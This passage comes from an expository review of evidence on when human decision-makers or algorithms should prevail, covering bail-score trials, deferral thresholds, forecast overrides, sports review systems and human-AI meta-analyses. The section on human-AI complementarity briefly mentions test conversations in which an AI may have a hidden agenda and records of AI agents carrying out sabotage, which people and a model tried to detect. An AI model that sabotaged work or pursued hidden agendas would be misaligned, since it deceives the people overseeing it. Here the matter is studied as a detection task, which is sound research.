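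The organisation also has to choose what to randomise. If it randomises by case, the same judge decides some cases with advice and others without it, so differences between judges cancel out. However, a judge may apply lessons from the advised cases to the rest. Randomising by judge avoids this, but with only ten judges, one unusually lenient judge can shift the result no matter how many cases the ten hear. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in four Utah counties that randomised by defendant and kept anyone arrested more than once in the same group each time.

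### Measuring errors that nobody can see

Randomising which cases get advice shows how the advice changes both kinds of error, though the selective labels problem remains. In a hypothetical trial, judges decide 1,000 cases without advice and another 1,000 with it.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then reoffended | 140 | 117 |
| Released, did not reoffend | 560 | 533 |
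| Detained | 300 | 350 |

The advice reduces wrongful releases from 14.0% to 11.7% of cases. To count the needless detentions, we would need to know how many of the detained people would have stayed out of trouble. Without advice, it could be anywhere from none to all 300 of them.

But people were assigned to the two groups by chance, so apart from luck, each group contains the same number, *N*, of people who would not reoffend if released. Judges without advice released 560 of these people and needlessly detained *N* − 560, while judges with advice released 533 and needlessly detained *N* − 533. The second figure is 27 higher whatever *N* is, so the advice raises needless detentions by 2.7 percentage points.

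Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, prove this in general. If a wrongful release costs 1 and a needless detention costs *c*, the advice changes the average loss per case by

(change in the share released who reoffend) − *c* × (change in the share released who do not)

In the example this is −0.023 + 0.027*c*. If the two errors are equally bad, the advice makes decisions worse by 0.4 points. If a needless detention is half as bad as a wrongful release, the advice helps. The break-even point is *c* = 23/27, or about 0.85.

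With the advice, the judges detained 50 more people, of whom 23 would have reoffended and 27 would not. Reoffending among the people released therefore fell from 20% to 18%, and a court that looked only at that group might call the advice a success. The judges chose better than chance, since detaining 50 more at random from the original 700 would have caught only 10 reoffenders. But this trial cannot show whether they would have done equally well by being stricter without any advice.

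The method assumes that the advice affects defendants only through the decision the researchers record, so defendants must not behave differently because they know the judge saw a score. It also assumes that one case doesn't affect the decision in another. But researchers don't need to know what else the judge considered, which is a great advantage over studies that rely on existing records.

### The Dane County trial

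Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score that dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges. Earlier studies had mostly compared courts before and after they adopted the score, with conflicting results. *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* lists four. Two found that the share of defendants released without bail rose by 20 and 11 percentage points, with no change in missed court dates or new crime. A third found that missed court dates fell from 30% to 24% and new crime from 20% to 15%. The fourth found a longer-term rise in missed court dates. Three of the four covered packages of reforms that included the score, so they could not isolate its effect.

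From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County, Wisconsin, instead showed the judge the PSA's scores and a bail recommendation at a randomly selected half of first hearings. The PSA uses a defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history to rate the risks of missing court and of new crime from 1 to 6, and to flag a raised risk of violence. A local formula then recommends either cash bail or a *signature bond*, which requires no payment.

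The 2025 analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, from interim data on about 40% of the trial's cases. The 2024 version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* gives the counts.

| Judge's decision | PSA's recommendation | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | 70 |
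| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |

Seeing the PSA reduced judges' disagreement with it from 30.1% to 24.5% of cases. The score affected which defendants had to pay cash bail more than it affected how many did, since judges demanded cash bail from 25.2% of defendants when they didn't see the score and 25.6% when they did.

It did not significantly improve the decisions. With new crime as the outcome, the overall error rate was essentially the same in both groups. Neither wrongful releases nor needless bail (bail for defendants who would not have committed a new crime on a signature bond) changed significantly. There was also no significant evidence that the judge overrode the PSA in the right cases.

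A modest effect could easily have gone undetected in the interim data. The standard error that Ben-Michael and colleagues used to plan for larger trials is 3.6 points, so the true change in the error rate could be as much as about 7 points in either direction. They calculated that 5,000 cases would give only a 62% chance of detecting a 5-point change. The same formula implies that an 80% chance would take about 7,700 cases.

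The full trial also showed no benefit. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that judges moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the judge saw the PSA, compared with 58% when the judge did not. But 28% of defendants in the PSA group and 27% in the other group committed a new offence before their case ended. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

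Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The score may have distinguished poorly between risky and safe defendants in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, so even perfect advice about bail could have prevented little misbehaviour.

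The county planned to print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from January 2020, four years before the final report, according to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019).

One weakness in the design is that prosecutors and defence lawyers saw the PSA when the judge did, so some defendants could have learned their scores. Judges could also order supervision or drug tests, which the 2025 analysis leaves out. If judges who saw a high score ordered closer supervision for people on signature bonds, the PSA may have affected behaviour without changing the bail decision. The method would then wrongly attribute that effect to better or worse bail decisions.

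### Would the score have done better alone?

The PSA was never used to decide cases by itself in Dane County, so researchers can only put bounds on how well it would have done. The table shows why those bounds are still informative. Among cases decided without advice, 195 people received signature bonds when the PSA would have recommended cash bail, and their later behaviour is on record. Another 89 people were given cash bail when the PSA would have recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows how they would have behaved on one.

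Even if none of the 89 would have committed a crime, which is the assumption most favourable to the PSA, the PSA would have imposed more needless bail than the judge unless at least 106 of the 195 (54%) reoffended. Only about a quarter of all defendants in the trial did, so a rate that high is unlikely. Using the actual outcomes and both groups of cases, Ben-Michael and colleagues find that the PSA alone would have imposed significantly more needless bail, with no significant difference in wrongful releases.

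Whether the judge or the PSA does better overall again depends on how bad each error is. Suppose that 60 of the 195 reoffended (an invented figure). The PSA would then have avoided 60 wrongful releases but imposed needless bail on the other 135. If all 89 people on the other side were harmless, the PSA would have spared them needless bail, leaving a net increase of 46. Even on this assumption, which favours the PSA, the judge is the better choice if needless bail is more than 1.3 times (60/46) as bad as a wrongful release.

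Using the real data and allowing for chance, Ben-Michael and colleagues put the threshold at 1.78. Below it, the data do not show which is better. The data did not favour the PSA at any cost ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 100. For women and for white defendants, the comparison was inconclusive at every ratio.

This trial therefore doesn't settle the question for anyone who thinks a new crime is worse than an unneeded demand for bail. People who hold the opposite view have a third option, never demanding cash bail, which the supporting information also tests. That rule does better than the judge once needless bail is counted as roughly twice as bad as a wrongful release. So over most of the range in which the judge clearly beats the PSA, abolishing cash bail would beat the judge.

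Ben-Michael and colleagues also searched for a rule, based on the PSA's three scores, that would show the PSA to the judge in only some cases. They required that a higher score never switch the rule from showing the PSA to withholding it. The best rule showed the PSA only when the violence flag was on and both other scores were fairly high. About 300 of the 1,891 defendants had the flag, and not all of them met the other conditions. The rule lowered the error rate by about 1 percentage point compared with never showing the PSA.

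In a second search, the researchers looked for cases in which the judge should follow the recommendation. They kept the judge's decision as the default and chose the PSA only if that would reduce errors under the worst assumption about hidden outcomes. This led to a similarly narrow group of high-risk defendants, with a gain of 0.35 points, or about one case in 285. Both gains are probably overstated, since the researchers measured them on the same data they had searched.

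The researchers also tested a language model, Meta's Llama 3. They told it to act as a Dane County judge, gave it the facts that go into the PSA, and asked for a yes-or-no decision with reasons. It was harsher than the human judge and imposed significantly more needless bail. Llama 3 dates from 2024, so this result is weak evidence about current models. It also wasn't given the other information that comes up at a hearing, and even a much better model would be limited without that information.

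### Why the two bail studies disagree

The study of 62 judges in a mid-Atlantic city estimated that an algorithm would do better than 90% of them, whereas the Dane County trial's results either favour the judge or are inconclusive. The main reason may be that the two studies treated strictness differently. Angelova and her co-authors compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, while Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations as they stood. In the cases the judge decided without advice, the PSA recommended cash bail 36% of the time and the judge required it 25% of the time. A rule that recommends bail that much more often will usually lead to more needless bail, even if it ranks defendants by risk better than the judge does.

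That was a fair test of Dane County's rule, but it doesn't show that the judge was better at recognising risky people. Researchers could test this by raising the PSA's cut-off until it recommended bail for 25% of defendants. The trial data would allow this, because the method can evaluate any rule that a computer can apply to every case.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cautions that such comparisons may also reflect the particular tool tested. It cites a survey of six pretrial scores, including the PSA, that measured how often a randomly chosen person who misbehaved had a higher score than one who did not. The results ranged from 64% to 73%, compared with 50% for guessing. The bail algorithm that Kleinberg and co-authors built in 2018 used machine learning instead of a short list of facts. In their simulations, it could cut crime by up to 24.7%, or the number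 of people jailed by up to 41.9%.

The humans also differed. Ben-Michael and colleagues say the same judge made the decisions in both groups. Since about one in ten judges in the other city probably beat the algorithm, a single good judge in Wisconsin would not contradict that study. The Dane County judge also held a hearing with lawyers for both sides, while the judges in the other city generally decided beforehand from a report.

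The Utah trial suggests how much depends on the court. It tested the same score in 9,855 cases, but judges there decided from paper files, without a hearing. Where the Wisconsin judge was more lenient than the PSA, the Utah judges were far harsher. Without seeing the PSA, they released only 18% of defendants without bail, although it recommended this for 66%. Among those who saw it, the share rose to about 24%. The same score can therefore push one court towards bail and another away from it. (The recommendations also depend on a formula that each jurisdiction sets for itself.)

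Imai and colleagues raise a deeper objection to how both bail studies define a correct decision. Both count bail or detention as correct if the defendant would have misbehaved when released, whether or not bail or detention would have prevented it. But some people would reoffend with or without bail, so bail achieves nothing for them. For others, bail prevents a crime, and for a few it may cause one. If Griffin and colleagues are right that bail changes the behaviour of only 5% of defendants, many "correct" demands for bail in Dane County did no good.

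To take this into account, researchers must estimate what each kind of defendant would do under both decisions, which requires stronger assumptions. In Utah, Imai and colleagues have to assume that they know everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's later behaviour. This is plausible because they obtained the files the judges read, but it would be much less plausible after a live hearing.

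### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

Many organisations already use a confidence threshold to divide cases between a machine and people, and can learn from it without tossing coins. The easiest situation to evaluate is one in which the machine also records a shadow verdict on the cases it hands over. Palomba and colleagues distinguish two measures that are easy to confuse. One is the change in accuracy on these deferred cases. The other is the change in accuracy over all cases, which is smaller by a fixed factor:

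overall gain = share of cases deferred × gain on the deferred cases

They used five datasets to test seven ways of choosing which cases to defer. The table uses the most accurate method for each dataset, and its last column applies the formula to their results.

| Dataset | Share deferred | Gain on deferred cases (points) | Overall gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 10% | 41.7 | 4.2 |
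| Small photographs | 10% | 26.5 | 2.7 |
| Hate speech | 10% | 29.5 | 3.0 |
| Chest X-rays | 20% | 20.9 | 4.2 |
| Pictures of galaxies | 10% | 9.6 | 1.0 |

For hate speech, the moderators are right far more often than the machine on the posts they receive. The overall gain of 3 points can hide this because they receive only a tenth of the posts. Having people judge every post would raise accuracy by only 1.9 points, so handing over the right tenth achieves more with far less work.

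The galaxy pictures are the exception. Handing over more than about 30% of them made the results worse, and the gain from handing over 10% was too small to distinguish from chance once Palomba and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran. They conclude that full automation would do as well on these pictures.

An average gain can also hide differences between groups. When a fifth of the X-rays were deferred, accuracy on those X-rays rose by 26.2 points for male patients. The gains for female patients were smaller and not statistically significant. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral helps men but not women. But a non-significant gain can still be real, and a direct test of the difference between the sexes, which they do not report, would be better evidence.

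Sometimes no shadow verdicts exist, as when a hospital lets a program diagnose patients on one side of a threshold and doctors diagnose the rest, with neither checking the other's cases. The two groups as a whole are not comparable, but patients just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike. Statisticians call comparing these patients a *regression discontinuity* design.

Suppose a program scores each scan by how much better a doctor is likely to do, and sends doctors the scans that score 0.70 or more. If the program is right on 80% of scans just below 0.70 and doctors are right on 86% of those just above, doctors are about 6 points better at the threshold. The hospital should then lower the threshold so that doctors get more scans. If doctors did worse there, the hospital should raise the threshold. At the best threshold, doctors and the program are equally accurate on scans near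 the cutoff.

The artificial data followed this pattern. At the threshold, people were 35.6 points less accurate than the machine when they handled 80% of cases, and 48.5 points more accurate when they handled 40%. When they handled 50% to 60%, the difference was not significant and overall accuracy was highest. On the real datasets, most of the differences at the threshold were not significant, partly because few cases lay close to it.

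The comparison applies only to cases near the threshold, and it assumes that nothing else changes abruptly there. Palomba and colleagues warn that people may try harder on cases they know the machine has passed to them, and cite an experiment in which telling people about the handover changed their performance. Staff who know the threshold might also nudge a score across it to avoid or attract a case. Warning signs would include cases bunched on one side of the threshold, or a jump there in recorded features such as patients' ages. The assumption could be wrong even if neither sign appears.

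An organisation that wants firmer evidence could combine the two approaches by tossing a coin only for cases close to the threshold. The human and the machine should be about equally good on those cases, so a wrong assignment would do little harm on average.

### When people change as they use the tool

The comparisons so far treat the human's skill as fixed, but people who work with a machine for months may come to rely on it too much, stop paying attention to it, or learn when to trust it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) separates four effects. In an invented trial, four groups of doctors have these results at the sixth month.

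| Access to advice | Correct decisions in month six |
|---|---|
| Never | 80% |
| For the first time in month six | 84% |
| Since the start | 78% |
| Until month five, then withdrawn | 76% |

The *immediate* effect is how much advice helps someone new to it, here 84 − 80 = +4 points. The *habituation* effect is how much months of use change people's performance with the advice, 78 − 84 = −6 points. The *global* effect of adopting the tool is the sum of the two, −2 points. The *skilling* effect is how much earlier use changes people's performance when they must work unaided, 76 − 80 = −4 points. The doctors here have lost skill, but in other settings a tool might teach its users something.

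Randomising by case would give the wrong result here. Each doctor would see advice on half the cases, and so might become half as habituated and lose half as much skill. If so, they would be right 81% of the time with advice and 78% without it. The trial would show a gain of 3 points, even though the tool lowers accuracy by 2 points when doctors use it all the time.

Wang and Baiocchi derive the size of this bias for three simple patterns of behaviour. In one, people agree with the machine more often the more they have used it. If the machine is right 80% of the time and constant use raises agreement by 20 points, a long trial that gives advice on half the cases understates the benefit of full adoption by 6 points. The benefit grows with agreement because, in this model, unaided people agree with the machine equally often whether it is right or wrong, so they can never be more accurate than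 it is. If people have information the machine lacks, relying on it more could do harm, and the trial would then overstate the benefit.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* design to measure all four effects. It randomises people into groups that always have advice, never have it, start getting it at different times or stop getting it at different times. Comparing the groups in any one month gives the four effects for that month, as in the table. A trial with 12 periods needs 24 groups, so it needs at least 24 people.

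In practice the design may need many more participants, because each comparison uses only some of them. In simulations of growing agreement, it needed at least about 175 participants to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomising by case when past use had a strong influence, and about 3,700 when the influence was weak. A court with ten judges could not run such a trial. If an organisation wants to know only the effect of full adoption, it is more efficient to give half its staff the tool throughout and the other half no tool. Where colleagues influence each other, the organisation may have to randomise whole departments or sites.

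Few trials have looked for such changes. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, published between January 2023 and June 2026. They used an AI research tool to find the papers and checked its output by hand. In 69% of the trials, researchers randomised by decision-maker, and in 19% by decision. Every trial included people who received advice more than once, but only 18.6% examined whether its effect changed with repeated use. Three-quarters of the trials took place in laboratories or used made-up cases, and the median participant made 28 decisions.

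The Dane County trial lasted much longer, but it randomised by case. Over two and a half years, judges saw the PSA at half of the hearings and could have applied what they learned from it at the other half. That would make the two groups of decisions more alike and hide some of the tool's effect, whether good or bad. An earlier analysis of the trial found no evidence that one case influenced the next, but Wang and Baiocchi note that its authors acknowledged their test might have been too weak to detect it.

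## What studies have found about when each should defer

The two bail studies each tested one kind of risk score in a particular court system, and their results differed. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on other tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI, which produces text or images. People using AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.53). But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, people using AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

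*Hedges' g* is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, the typical spread of scores among participants. It lets researchers combine experiments that measured different things, such as diagnoses and essays. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, g = 0.53 is a gain of 5.3 points. The average person using AI would then outscore about 70% of people without it, if scores follow a bell curve.

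The negative figure rests on 171 results from 54 experiments, much less evidence than the positive one. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results shrinks the negative figure to −0.20. The comparison is also slightly unfair to combinations, because whichever of the two scored higher in an experiment may have done so partly by luck. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

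Experiments with earlier systems gave similar results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of them using non-generative AI. On average, humans and AI together did better than humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of humans alone or AI alone by 0.23.

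### Why a pooled average cannot set a rule

The 2024 average of g = −0.23 combines two opposite results. People and AI together beat either alone by g = 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. The average would therefore mislead an organisation in either situation.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that ran the same experiment on several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. People judged 55% of the reviews correctly on their own and 69% with the AI's help, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. They identified 81% of the birds correctly on their own and 90% with help.

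The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. There may also be a simpler reason. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. People who seldom change their minds will score about the same as they would have alone, which is a good result only if they are better than the AI.

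In the 2026 results, combinations of people and generative AI beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the people were. Giving a skilled person AI advice may therefore add less than the 2024 figures suggest.

Both meta-analyses mainly provide evidence about one rule, in which the human may override the machine on any case. They are evidence against that rule where the machine is better, but a poor guide to rules that divide the work in advance. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the work this way, and their average effect was g = 0.22, with a margin of error from −0.42 to 0.87. In the 2026 analysis, human-machine combinations did better relative to the stronger party when the work was divided, by a margin that chance would produce about 3% of the time. But Vaccaro and colleagues examined many features of the experiments without correcting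 for the number of comparisons, and they call this part exploratory.

The experiments also differed greatly. In the 2026 comparison with the better of the two, about 94% of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. The average combines speed, accuracy and creative quality across many kinds of people and AI, so a hospital cannot use it to decide whether its radiologists should overrule its software.

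### When human overrides catch the machine's mistakes

In August 2016, the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing its call workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report. Workers still decided which reports to investigate. But if the predicted risk of foster placement was high enough, the system labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

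A technical fault then created an accidental experiment by making the software sometimes read facts about a family as zero, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with what workers had seen and done. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

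Workers resisted many of the wrong scores. They investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory, but 57% of those that had the label only because of the fault. Among reports with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others. They investigated reports that should have been mandatory about equally often whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. They were worse at noticing scores that were too high than scores that were too low, except in the top band.

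The workers had heard the call and could look up the original records, which were correct. The machine should have had the information in those records too. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this information and experience both probably helped, and they wonder whether staff hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

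This is good evidence that people can catch faulty inputs when they have their own route to the facts. It is much weaker evidence that they should overrule a score that is working properly, because the study mostly compares workers' decisions with the correct score rather than with what happened to the children. Social workers did offer services to more than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores in the 11–15 band, compared with 15% of the others. But the selective labels problem remains for the reports that workers dismissed, because there was no investigation to show whether those families needed services.

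### Adjusting sales forecasts

Sales forecasting avoids most of that problem. Software produces a forecast for every product, a planner may change it, and the company keeps both figures, so it can later check which was closer to actual sales.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 sales forecasts that planners at four companies could adjust. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), which describes the same research, reports that planners adjusted about 75% of the forecasts, and that at three of the companies this lowered the average error by only 3.6 percentage points. More than a third of their upward adjustments went in the wrong direction, as when a planner raises a forecast from 600 to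 650 and the company sells 580.

Fildes and Goodwin calculated that the average error would have fallen by more than 20 points if these planners had made only their downward adjustments. They found the pattern and measured the gain in the same data, so a company that adopted the rule would probably gain less.

The researchers' explanation is that large changes take courage, so planners make them only when they have a good reason, such as knowing that a customer is about to leave. Planners often make small changes just to show that they are doing something. Upward changes are biased by optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage.

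At the fourth company, a retailer, planners' upward adjustments seemed to double the average error, from 32% to 65%. But the planners were often estimating how much stock would prevent a product from selling out, which is higher than the most likely level of sales. The researchers scored these estimates as sales forecasts, so the measured error can be a misleading guide to how good the overrides were.

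A later test supports the earlier finding about the direction of adjustments more than the explanation for it. In *Forecast value added in demand planning* (2025), Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward ones, particularly large ones, usually improved it. However, there was only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked, and they seemed to react to irrelevant cues.

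Results also vary between companies. *Measuring the Accuracy of Judgmental Adjustments to SKU-level Demand Forecasts* examines one manufacturer of everyday consumer goods, where adjustments reduced the average absolute error by about 10% and helped significantly more often than they hurt.

The size and direction of an adjustment are hard to use as conditions for a rule, because the company learns them only after the planner has made the change. It could ignore small changes, but planners who knew this might make bigger ones. A product's age is easier to use. In a field experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, merchants' overrides of an automated decision tool reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. The overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining ones. One plausible reason is that software has less history to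 learn from when a product is new. Product age is therefore worth testing as a condition elsewhere, but a single retailer's experience with an older tool doesn't justify a general rule.

### Finding the cases where people are right

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured how often people are right where a language model is wrong. They assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources, testing knowledge, fact-checking, reading long documents and detecting deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer as its response. More than 420 members of the public also answered questions, with at least three people per question.

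The researchers dropped one source of questions that the model answered almost perfectly, and reported results for 952 questions they had not used to tune their methods. The model was right on 68.9% of these, and the majority of the human participants was right on 49.9%. The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9%.

Those three figures imply that both were right on about 41% of questions, and that the model was right and people wrong on about 28%. When exactly one was right, it was the model three times out of four. A sorting method that always picked whichever was right would have been right on about 78%.

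The best method that Xu and colleagues tried, which handed questions to people based on how confident the model and the people were, reached 69.3% accuracy. The gain of 0.4 points is about four questions out of 952, far too few to distinguish from luck. The method helped so little because the model's confidence was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. On the deception questions, its confidence separated the two no better than chance.

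In the photograph study described earlier, by contrast, low confidence did pick out the images on which people were more accurate. An organisation can't assume that a confidence threshold will work until it has checked the threshold on its own cases.

Sorting by type of question would not have helped much either. People beat the model on only one of the eight remaining sources, a set of conversations in which an AI may have a hidden agenda, and only by one question out of 60. In records of AI agents at work, people detected sabotage that resembled everyday fraud, while the model detected sabotage hidden in routine operations. These patterns hint at a finer division but still need to be tested on new questions.

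They also tried showing people the model's two likeliest answers with explanations. On the 122 questions where the model was least confident, this raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about level with the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, a rise that could have been chance. The help made people agree with the model more, but did not clearly make them better at catching its mistakes.

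Specialists might have caught more errors than these participants did, especially on the science questions. But GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, and a stronger model would make fewer errors for people to catch.

### When machines overrule people

Tennis provides unusually clear evidence about machines overruling people. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a line judge's call and have the Hawk-Eye camera system settle it. Hawk-Eye recorded where every ball landed, challenged or not, and at some tournaments it did so even before players could challenge calls. Researchers can therefore count the officials' mistakes before and after their calls became open to review.

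In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) did this for 698 men's matches, 109 of them without review. The table gives their raw figures for balls that landed within 100 mm of a line.

| Errors per 100 close calls | Wrongly called in | Wrongly called out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without review | 5.61 | 8.28 | 13.89 |
| With review, before any correction | 6.19 | 6.27 | 12.46 |
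| With review, after corrections | 4.10 | 4.92 | 9.02 |

Review reduced the final number of errors by about 35%, and both kinds became rarer. Players failed to correct almost three-quarters of the officials' mistakes, however, so letting the machine make every call would have removed far more. (Hawk-Eye's average error is reported to be 3.6 mm, so it would have got a few of the closest calls wrong.)

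The prospect of being overruled also changed the officials' own calls. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the share that officials wrongly called "in" rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it, the share they wrongly called "out" fell by 4.1 percentage points. A likely reason is that a wrong "out" call stops play. If Hawk-Eye reverses it, the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and either choice may start an argument.

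Having a machine that could correct them doesn't seem to have made tennis officials careless. After adjusting for differences between the matches, Almog and colleagues estimate that the officials' error rate on close calls fell by 1.1 percentage points overall (standard error 0.8) and by 2.3 points for shots during rallies, which are slower than serves. But it rose by 7.3 points on serves landing within 20 mm of the line.

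A forecast that assumed no change in officials' behavior would have predicted 3.71 uncorrected "in" errors and 6.49 uncorrected "out" errors per 100 close calls. The actual total was lower, but there were more "in" errors than predicted. The forecast would have overstated the value of review if a wrong "in" call did more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call. The harms are not that unequal in tennis, but they often are in medicine and criminal justice.

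The tournaments did not adopt review at random. When the researchers compared only events observed both with and without it, the shift towards "in" calls was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant. However, their comparisons within matches also suggest that review affected officials' calls. After Hawk-Eye reversed a call, officials became less likely to repeat that type of mistake.

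Major League Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026. The umpire calls each pitch a ball or a strike, and the batter, pitcher or catcher may ask for a binding electronic review. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,447 challenges by late August, of which 53.6% succeeded. That rate covers only the calls players challenged, and they left many mistaken calls unchallenged. As with the insurance appeals, it therefore doesn't measure how often the original decisions were wrong.

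Umpires' calls moved closer to the machine's strike zone than the trend of earlier seasons would predict. After a reversal, umpires adjusted their next calls near that edge of the zone, but the effect did not consistently last into the next game. The league changed its definition of the strike zone in the same year, so Lee and colleagues cannot tell how much of the overall shift was due to the reviews.

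The evidence for Auto GCAS, the system that pulls fighter aircraft out of a dive, consists mainly of counts of aircraft and pilots saved. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Lockheed Martin's figure covers a little under five years and comes to about 2.5 aircraft a year. The earlier accident rate was similar. DefenceTalk reports that between 1992 and 2004, pilots flew working American F-16s into the ground 34 times, or about 2.6 times a year, and 24 people died.

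The similar rates are consistent with a system that prevents most such accidents, but the number of aircraft and their flying hours differed between the periods. To test the system properly, researchers would also need to know how many equipped aircraft hit the ground anyway, and how often the system took control when the pilot was in no danger. Without that evidence, the main argument for letting the system overrule the pilot is that the pilot is unable to act.

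### Independent verdicts with a second human

Most of the experiments let people see the machine's answer before they decide. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested an alternative called the *hybrid confirmation tree*. A person and a machine judge the case separately. If they agree, their verdict stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the machine's answer, breaks the tie.

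The researchers reanalysed 10 existing datasets with more than 41,000 yes-or-no judgements on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos, news headlines and the risk of rearrest. Using people's unaided answers, they calculated what the tree would have decided with the machine and every possible pair of people. They compared these decisions with those of people who had received the machine's advice. The tree was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and 4.45 points on average.

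The difference comes from how each method handles disagreement. The first person and the machine disagreed on about 34 of every 100 cases. The machine was right in 21 of these and the person in 13.

| Who settles the disagreement | Right when the machine is right (21 cases) | Right when the person is right (13 cases) | Total right out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person, after seeing the advice | 7 | 10 | 17 |
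| A second person, without advice | 15 | 6 | 21 |
| The machine, always | 21 | 0 | 21 |

People who received advice mostly stuck to their own answer. When the machine was right, they accepted its advice in only 34% of disagreements, while the second person independently reached the same answer in 71%. The second person was worse at rejecting the machine's mistakes, with a rate of 47% against 80% for advised people. People and machines often find the same cases misleading. But the machine was right more often, so the tree gained more than it lost.

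The last row, which follows from the same figures, weakens the case for the tree because letting the machine win every disagreement would have been about as accurate on average, without needing a second person. Berger and colleagues report that the tree beat the machine in some datasets, those where advised people already did. Where the machine is clearly stronger, accuracy alone does not justify the tree, though it is probably better than advice for an organisation that needs a person to approve each decision.

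The tree also uses more labour, since it needs the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. A fairer test might compare it with two advised people. The tree did 1 to 3.3 points worse than advice when the second person came from the least accurate third of participants, but 5.6 to 17 points better when that person came from the most accurate third. In the latter case, the least skilled first deciders gained most. A department could therefore let junior staff judge every case and keep its best people for the disagreements.

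Explaining the machine's advice did not usually close the gap. The tree was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons with explained advice, about equal in two and worse in three. All three losses came from a study of fake hotel reviews. People in that study were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance, and the machine was right 87% of the time, so letting a person break ties lost much of the machine's accuracy.

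### Conditions and evidence

| Condition | Who should prevail | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is more accurate alone, and people see its advice | The machine, on most cases | Fairly strong. Both meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues find that combinations fall short of the better party on average. |
| People are more accurate alone, and see the machine's advice | The human | Moderate. The combination beat both in the 2024 analysis, but the gain is less clear with generative AI. |
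| The machine's inputs may be faulty, and people can check the original facts | The human | Moderate. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied real decisions, but in one county and without randomisation. |
| A planner lowers a sales forecast, especially by a lot | The human | Fairly strong. The pattern appears in 2009 and again in the larger analysis by Fildes and colleagues. |
| A planner raises a sales forecast | The machine, unless the planner has a specific reason | Fairly strong on average, though companies differ. |
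| A product is new rather than established | The human for new products, the machine for established ones | Limited to one retailer's field experiment. |
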